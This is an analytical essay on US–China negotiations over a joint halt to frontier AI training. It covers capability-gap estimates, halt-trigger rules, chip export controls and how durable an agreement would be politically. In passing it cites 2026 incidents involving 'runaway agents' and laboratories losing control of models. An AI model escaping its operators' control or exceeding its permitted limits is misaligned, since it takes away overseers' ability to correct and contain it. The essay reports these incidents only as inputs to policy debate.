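Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has come from the United States. Up to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The scores of individual models are less certain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from April, but its margin of error ran from 139.8 to 153.2, so it could have been well behind o3 or well ahead of it.

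CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solve. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times higher.

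DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can't prepare a model for a test they have never seen, so CAISI's figure is probably closer to the truth. CAISI works for a government that wants to lead, but it chose its tests before it had the results.

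The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. These figures measure performance rather than time, and a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

Even the number of months by which China trails depends on how the lag is defined. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so an American model seldom has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 in December, and American models scored 143 in April and 147 in August. Measuring from the April model puts China eight months behind, which is too many because the Chinese model is better, while measuring from the August model gives four months, which is too few because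 the Chinese model is worse. A line fitted through the American scores would give about six months.

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The lag of 6 to 10 months in the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests was also for open-weight models. Neither figure measures China's position, because China's Qwen3-Max is closed and OpenAI has published an open-weight model. The open–closed gap affects how soon terrorists and criminals could get a dangerous capability, while bargaining over a halt depends on the gap between the two countries.

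All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the measured one. A six-month lead is a round number used as an example, and it may be slightly low.

### A six-month lead under two rules

Suppose an American model crosses the agreed threshold on 1 January. Chinese models are six months behind and improving at the same pace. The parties meet the exit conditions a year later, and both countries resume training.

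Under an own-model rule, each country stops only when its own model crosses the threshold. If an American model crosses in January and a Chinese model reaches the same level in July, the Americans stop in January and the Chinese train until July. Under a first-crossing rule, both countries stop when either one's model crosses, so both stop in January.

| Rule | American halt | Chinese halt | American lead on resumption |
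|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | None | None | 6 months |
| Own-model rule | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| First-crossing rule | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

If the parties needed only four months to meet the exit conditions, China would never stop under the own-model rule, and the American lead would fall to two months.

The leading power therefore prefers the first-crossing rule, which stops both countries when either one's model crosses the threshold, while the trailing power prefers the own-model rule, which stops each country only when its own model does. Beijing could argue that its models have shown nothing dangerous, so it shouldn't have to stop because of an American discovery. Washington could reply that six more months of Chinese training would produce a second dangerous model and defeat the purpose of a joint halt. Washington's argument is stronger on safety, but accepting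 it would also preserve the American lead.

A treaty could adopt the own-model rule by accident if it defined "frontier" as the best model in the world. A Chinese developer could then keep training until it matched the Americans, because none of that training would count as frontier training. To preserve a six-month American lead, the treaty would have to forbid China from building models that America already has, and Beijing would probably object.

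Each side would compare a constant six-month American lead with what it expects to happen without a halt. Under the first-crossing rule, Chinese leaders would lose the chance to catch up if they expected to do so within two years, and American leaders would lose a larger lead if they expected theirs to grow to two years. If both governments are optimistic, both could regard the freeze as a defeat. Agreement would be easier if each were unsure whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

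The leading power would also have some control over when a halt began, since the evidence would probably appear first in its own companies' tests. It could test hard for the dangerous capability if its lead were shrinking, so that a halt would preserve what remained, and test more slowly if its lead were growing. Beijing would therefore want a say in the testing even if it trusted the American results.

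Cheating would also have unequal effects. If the United States led by six months and one side trained in secret for six months before inspectors noticed, a secret Chinese effort would close the gap, while an American one would extend the lead to a year. The cheater would gain six months in either case, but the United States may fear a tie far more than China fears falling further behind.

### If other work continues

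The example assumes that nothing changes during the halt. In practice, factories would keep making chips, researchers would keep looking for better methods, and companies would keep selling their existing models.

The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If both countries doubled their computing power during the halt, the ratio would still be nine to one. If America's grew by half, from 90 units to 135, and China's tripled, from 10 to 30, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to one. The ratio probably matters more than the absolute difference, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last.

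American export controls would therefore affect the result of a halt even if the treaty never mentioned them. If the controls stay tight, China's stock of chips grows slowly and America resumes training with most of its advantage. If the controls fail or Washington lifts them, China can use the halt to buy and build what it lacks.

Research on algorithms could narrow or widen the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American work. They follow it by training on the answers of American models, adopting savings that American companies have already proved, buying similar training data at a lower price and reading what American researchers publish. If ideas kept spreading this way during a halt, China might recover four of its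 six months in know-how alone. But if American companies kept their methods secret, they could use their computing power to run many more experiments, and their lead would grow.

Exempting research is also bad for safety, whichever country gains. Both countries would end the halt knowing how to train much more capable models, and they might do so within weeks.

Deployment probably favours the United States, because more computing power lets it run more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. But China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and its DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests CAISI used to compare costs. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that having the better model may matter less than putting AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A long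 halt would test this, because the models would stop changing and the two countries would compete only in how they used them.

### What each side suspects

Americans suspect that Beijing would use a halt to catch up. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that America and its allies approach the competition "from a position of great strength" and should not squander it.

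Bessent seems to think similarly. When he announced plans for the AI dialogue in November, he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. He was offering to talk as the leader, and nothing in the reported speech suggests that he would negotiate over the lead.

China suspects that Washington would use a halt to make its advantage permanent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development while keeping chips from China. China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan observes that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with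 Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. His comments appear in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the article is its version of a Global Times report, so the selection of experts is hardly neutral.

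The Chinese suspicion has some basis, however, since Western accounts of American policy describe much the same aim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Biden administration's restrictions on chips and expertise as "a containment strategy", driven partly by a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy of slowing China down to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. China would be negotiating a halt with a country that has already spent years trying to slow it down.

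Both suspicions could be true even if the fear is sincere, because an official who fears the danger can still welcome a rule that helps his own country. The own-model rule would confirm Washington's suspicion, and the first-crossing rule would confirm Beijing's.

### Amodei's condition for slowing down

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says this "does not mean halting model training".

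Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the American lead is seven or eight months, America could delay its progress alone by only that long before China caught up. Slowing down more gradually wouldn't lengthen the delay. At half speed, America would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months, but it would have delayed its own progress by only seven. To get a full year or two, America needs a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

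Amodei wants both China's cooperation and a longer American lead. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on smuggling, block remote access to data centres abroad and act against distillation. He believes such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, says Amodei contradicts himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. A longer lead would let America slow down for longer by itself, so the two aims don't quite contradict each other, but pursuing that lead makes the last of the three steps harder.

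Pressure could make China more willing to agree by worsening its prospects without a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei says America should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to agree.

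The November essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for dangerous models, has reflected similar reasoning since February 2026, when the company rewrote it and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

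These are the views of one company and its head, who has a commercial interest in the outcome, but Trump's remarks about keeping America's lead follow the same logic. That logic may be sensible for whoever is ahead, but two rivals can't both follow it and reach a joint halt, because only one can lead. The trailing power would never pause, and the leader would resume training as soon as its rival drew near.

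Some American researchers think the lead would last longer than Amodei's limit implies. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months less American work to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. The slowdown in China would do more to keep Chinese laboratories from overtaking America than from catching up, because they could still learn from everything the Americans had released before stopping.

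Parrack also thinks America has room to slow down because it has more computing power, but considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and America couldn't. If five American companies split America's 90 units of computing power equally, each would have 18 against China's 10, and a nine-to-one advantage would shrink to less than two to one. If these researchers are right about America's lead, America has less need for an agreement with China, which makes a safer American programme more likely and a joint halt less likely.

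### Ways to even out the cost

A simultaneous halt is the simplest and safest arrangement, but it favours the leading power. Negotiators could reduce that advantage by letting the trailing power train for a few more months. In the example, three extra months would halve the American lead and leave Chinese models three months short of the threshold. This would be a real concession to China and less dangerous than letting it reach the threshold, but both sides would need to be able to measure the remaining distance.

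Compensation through chip access would favour China. If Washington let China buy another 10 units, China's computing power would double and the American advantage would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. China could use the chips to run existing models in hospitals and factories during the halt, then use them for training once it resumed, and America couldn't take them back.

Washington could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in monthly instalments as long as inspectors confirmed that Chinese training had stopped. It could instead rent China computing power in data centres outside China and switch it off if China broke the agreement. Beijing would probably dislike renting, since the goal of its industrial policy is technology that foreigners can't cut off. Amodei wants to block such remote access altogether.

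Sharing safety research would help both countries. The trailing power might gain slightly more, because the leading power has studied more capable models. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would be useful with or without a halt, but it wouldn't make up for a lost lead or persuade China to accept second place, because both countries would benefit regardless of who was ahead.

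A time limit deals more directly with the Chinese fear of a permanent disadvantage. The halt might expire after a year unless both governments renewed it. This favours China more than an indefinite freeze would, because China could resume the race if it thought America was using the halt to stay ahead. America would get some protection too, because it could refuse to renew if China had been gaining ground in chips or algorithms. But both would prepare for the restart, and America, with nine times the computing power, would be better prepared. A government could also let the halt expire before anyone had made the models safer.

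The fairest combination is probably a simultaneous halt with a renewal date and chips delivered to China in instalments. China would stop frontier training immediately and get some of the computing power it lacks, while America would keep its lead in models but lose part of its lead in chips. Washington is unlikely to offer this soon. Trump signalled in November that chip restrictions would stay, and even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, would keep them in place while talking to China.

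## Would the shared fears survive political change in Washington and Beijing?

In September 2026 Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. His public statements probably changed more than his view of how dangerous AI is.

Political change can affect how much leaders fear a danger, whether they say so in public and whether they discuss it with the rival, and these often change separately. When China cut off military talks in August 2022, for example, a collision between warships was as dangerous as before, but each side had less reason to be confident about what the other would do. In the two-state model, fear corresponds to pL, the loss a state expects from one programme, while talks mainly affect q, the probability it assigns to the rival halting.

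### American policy under two presidents

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump rescinded Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Three weeks later in Paris, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean he still opposed guardrails.

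His November statements were mixed. In the APEC speech in which he rejected "globalist" regulation, he also said super intelligence had some negative aspects that needed great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A day or so later he told the White House press that its problem was that "it may be too super". By then he had political reasons to sound more careful. KJZZ notes that he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of technology outages, and that midterm voters in both parties had opposed unchecked data centre growth.

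Policy changed less than the speeches did, with one important exception.

| Policy | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of very large training runs | Required by the 2023 order | Ended in January 2025 |
| Government testing for cyber and biological dangers | AI Safety Institute | Continues under a new name |
| Controls on chip exports to China | Introduced in October 2022 | Largely kept |
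| Human control of military AI | Nuclear launch decisions | Major military actions, by Bessent's account |
| Official AI talks with China | One meeting, in May 2024 | Resumed in September 2026 |

The exception is the reporting rule, the only item in the table that applied to training. If a halt rested on an executive order, a future president could drop it just as quickly.

The testing institute has been renamed twice under Trump and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but these changes were mostly a matter of wording. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether recent changes in the institute's staff and leadership have weakened it. That question matters more than the name, because a government that loses its testers could still fear a danger but be unable to recognise it.

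The chip controls, which reflect US fear of China, have also lasted, though with reversals. In 2025 Trump banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Late that year his administration allowed sales of the more advanced H200.

### Congress and the next two years

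Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with a few results outstanding. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) explains that most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto of a safety law, at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate would have to join them. A treaty with China would also need two-thirds of the Senate, and so at least 12 Republican votes.

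The new Congress will probably take AI dangers more seriously and make bargaining with China harder. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A law requiring such reports would give the US-China incident channel the domestic reporting it currently lacks.

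The same article lists chip export controls among the measures with the best chance of passing. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, GZERO Media predicts that lawmakers will add more chip controls to the annual defence bill, probably in December. Beijing may therefore see the same American committees issue both a demand for safety and new chip restrictions.

The election result is weak evidence that voters share the fears proposed as triggers. WilmerHale says candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters also approved many local restrictions on data centres, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The institute generally opposes regulation, but it is right that a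 vote against a local data centre is little evidence of concern about pathogens or escaped agents.

Trump's existing AI policies never depended on new legislation, so the midterm elections leave them in place, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). His successor could rescind them in January 2029.

Beijing has to consider whether Trump's successor would also keep an agreement. If Chinese leaders put the chance that Trump would keep it at 90 per cent, and the chance that the next president would also keep it at 80 per cent, the chance that it survives both is 72 per cent. In the earlier stag hunt, a state needed about 74 per cent confidence in its rival before halting, so China would refuse, even though it trusted each president fairly well. Washington could make the same calculation about Xi and his successor.

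### Chinese policy since the Third Plenum

Since 2024 Chinese leaders have asked for more AI safety and much more AI development. In its decision at the Third Plenum in July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. Elsewhere it named AI among the strategic industries to develop, and it dealt with generative AI in a passage about managing the internet.

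In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In October the Central Committee, in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, urged the country to take the lead in industrial uses of AI, and added a sentence on governing the technology.

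Version 2.0 of the safety framework, which appeared between the last two of these documents, made the warnings clearer. But the leadership gave officials a measurable target of 70 per cent adoption and no comparable target for safety. If the two aims conflict, local officials and industrial ministries know that adoption is the one their superiors can check.

The internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security have more reason to stress the dangers, because their job is to control dangerous technology. But they may not be reliable advocates of a halt. The ministry is a spy agency that would find advanced AI useful, and its most pointed warnings have been about American models. He Lifeng, a vice premier who manages economic policy, leads the talks with Washington.

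Chinese officials say they want specialised AI for industry, not an all-powerful superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If so, China would give up less than the United States by halting. But Alibaba's road map to superintelligence is hard to reconcile with this claim, and the leadership could change its aims if it thought superintelligence was within reach.

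One-party rule has not made Chinese policy especially stable. The government defended strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in late 2022. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but replaced it in the 2025 plan with a general promise of legislation for AI's healthy development. The foreign minister and the defence minister each lost his job in 2023 after less than eight months in office.

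The next Party congress is due in 2027. Xi could stay on, but He Lifeng will be 72, and senior officials have usually retired at 68, though Xi has made exceptions. American elections happen on known dates, but Beijing could change its policy at any time, and other governments might first learn of it from a cancelled meeting.

### Talks that stopped

Both governments have interrupted talks with the other over unrelated disputes.

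| Talks | What interrupted them | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Military talks, 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in November 2023 |
| Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, 2023 | A Chinese balloon over the United States | He went four months late |
| Nuclear arms control talks, 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | No further round under Biden |
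| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | No second meeting before Biden left office | No official AI dialogue until September 2026 |

In 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs. Both countries had said they wanted progress on those problems, which is probably why suspending the talks seemed a useful penalty. A shared fear of AI could likewise make AI talks a more attractive target in a crisis, because canceling something the other side values is an easy way for a state to show anger.

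Leaders can still agree on a principle while lower-level talks are suspended. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear launch decisions in November 2024, four months after China suspended the arms control talks. A halt would be much harder to run without lower-level talks, because specialists would have to decide whether a trigger had occurred, check that training had stopped and judge when to let it resume.

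### Did the disputes around Shenzhen reach the AI talks?

The Shenzhen summit tested whether AI talks could continue during a quarrel. On 16 November, hours before Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened the chip controls. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers must now identify their users before they get access to the chips, and exporters face extra licensing rules for five other countries, the Los Angeles Times reports. Chinese officials called the rules "economic coercion", according to Capital FM's *As Trump and Xi meet, China’s AI dreams face an unexpected hurdle*.

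Shortly before, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom American intelligence reports linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Capital FM describes the alleged link as unproven, and the Chinese foreign ministry called it a smear. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat, told The Business Times that China was suffering collateral damage from American infighting.

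The meetings went ahead anyway. Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up between the two presidents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The two countries held their first farm trade talks under the new Board of Trade on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November.

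This was partly because the AI talks and chip controls were carefully kept separate. Bessent left chip controls out of the alert system for AI incidents that he proposed in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He also handles both subjects. He spent months pushing for the November rule, which his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who leads the AI talks for America, therefore sees no contradiction in also restricting China's AI. It is less clear whether Chinese officials will keep accepting that arrangement, because they regard the controls as an attempt to contain their country.

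The AI talks also depend on the trade relationship. China's commerce ministry says the first round was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That probably helped in November, because neither side wanted to upset the trade truce. But the truce expires in January, and The Business Times says its renewal depends largely on a pause in new American technology restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too.

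The two presidents' friendship is another fragile basis for cooperation. Trump told Xi they would have no problems "as long as you and I are in charge". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said in Global Times that the midterms had not altered Trump's basic approach to China, but a later president could change it.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that Trump feels free to approve AI talks because he is confident America is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In September Trump put the American lead at a year or more, but his government's testing centre had estimated eight months in the spring. If officials persuaded him that the lead was smaller, he might become less willing to talk, even though AI would be just as dangerous.

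The November disputes also didn't involve Taiwan, the cause of China's suspensions in 2022 and 2024. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. The AI talks have survived a row over chips and spying, but nobody knows whether they would survive a large arms sale to Taipei.

### Whether incidents make fear last

People who hope for a halt often expect a frightening incident to create lasting support for one. Good precedents support part of this expectation. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they kept it beyond the end of the Cold War. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments adopted conventions on early warning and assistance that remain in force.

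But keeping those agreements required little sacrifice. After the Cuban crisis, both superpowers went on building missiles. The 1963 test ban stopped American, British and Soviet nuclear explosions in the atmosphere but allowed them to continue underground. An AI incident could similarly produce a permanent warning channel but no lasting limit on training.

A closer precedent for a halt comes from biology. In 2014, after American laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later, once it had a procedure for reviewing such work. The pause ended in an orderly way, but it covered only one country's funding of a small field. A halt to frontier training would have far richer opponents, who would press for an earlier end.

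Covid-19 shows that a shared disaster can lead countries to blame each other instead of working together to prevent the next one. Both countries suffered badly, but Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. In 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus research in China, an order that treated the danger as real and China as a source of it.

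The AI incidents of 2026 put runaway agents on the agenda for the talks, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. But Chinese officials have blamed American companies for the incidents, and Bessent has blamed Chinese models.

A government can most easily blame the other country when that country's AI system caused the harm. If American and Chinese laboratories each lost control of one of their own models in the same year, both governments would struggle to treat the danger as foreign. But officials might forget the incidents before a halt had lasted long enough, so they would have to write binding rules while they were still alarmed.

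### How to make an agreement last

Legislation is the obvious way to keep a new president from abandoning a halt. A law could require companies to stop training when regulators in both countries confirmed a trigger, and only Congress could repeal it. Such laws can last. Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China since 2011, and the ban has survived three presidents. But the ban also suggests that Congress finds it easier to restrict dealings with China than to make commitments to it. A president could also enforce the halt weakly. China's legislature could pass a matching law quickly, but China has no independent court that could make the Party obey it.

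A treaty would be harder to get and still wouldn't be permanent. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it. Chan thinks any arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A technical annex would keep an agreement from going out of date. The main text would state the duty to halt, and the annex would list the tests and thresholds, which specialists could revise without reopening the whole agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such an annex, and in 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to it, even though Russia and Western governments were bitterly divided over the use of Novichok in Britain. However, a small change to a test could decide whether both countries stop training. Letting each government veto revisions may leave the annex obsolete, but without a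 veto, opponents at home will say that foreign experts control the country's AI industry.

A standing expert body could keep records, settle technical disputes and preserve working relationships when ministers change. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a body in 1972, and it continued through the worst years of the late Cold War. But either government can stop attending. In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the commission for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and three months later suspended its participation in the treaty. A government can also weaken the body by cutting its budget or replacing its experts.

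Automatic review forces both governments to re-examine the evidence, but it also gives opponents a known date to organize around. The US-China science agreement of 1979 came up for renewal roughly every five years, mostly without trouble. In 2023 critics in Congress wanted to end it, and the two governments kept it going with short extensions. They renewed it in December 2024 only after limiting it to basic research and excluding AI. If a halt came up for review in autumn 2028, the review would take place during a US presidential campaign.

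Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules for the incident channel. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides should agree on what counts as a serious risk, how quickly they must report an incident and what happens if one of them fails to. It also quotes a California state senator's suggestion that his state could move first while the federal government is slow. California could require its companies to report incidents whoever is president, but the US Constitution bars it from making its own treaty with China, and Trump's Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws.

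A notice period would deal more directly with the fear that the next leader will abandon a halt. Each country could promise to give six months' warning before resuming frontier training and to admit inspectors until then. If a new American president gave notice, China could prepare and resume on the same day, so it would lose little from having trusted the previous president. That would reduce s in the model, so each country would need less confidence in its rival to agree to a halt. The notice period wouldn't help against secret training, and companies in both countries would spend the six months preparing to restart as fast as possible.
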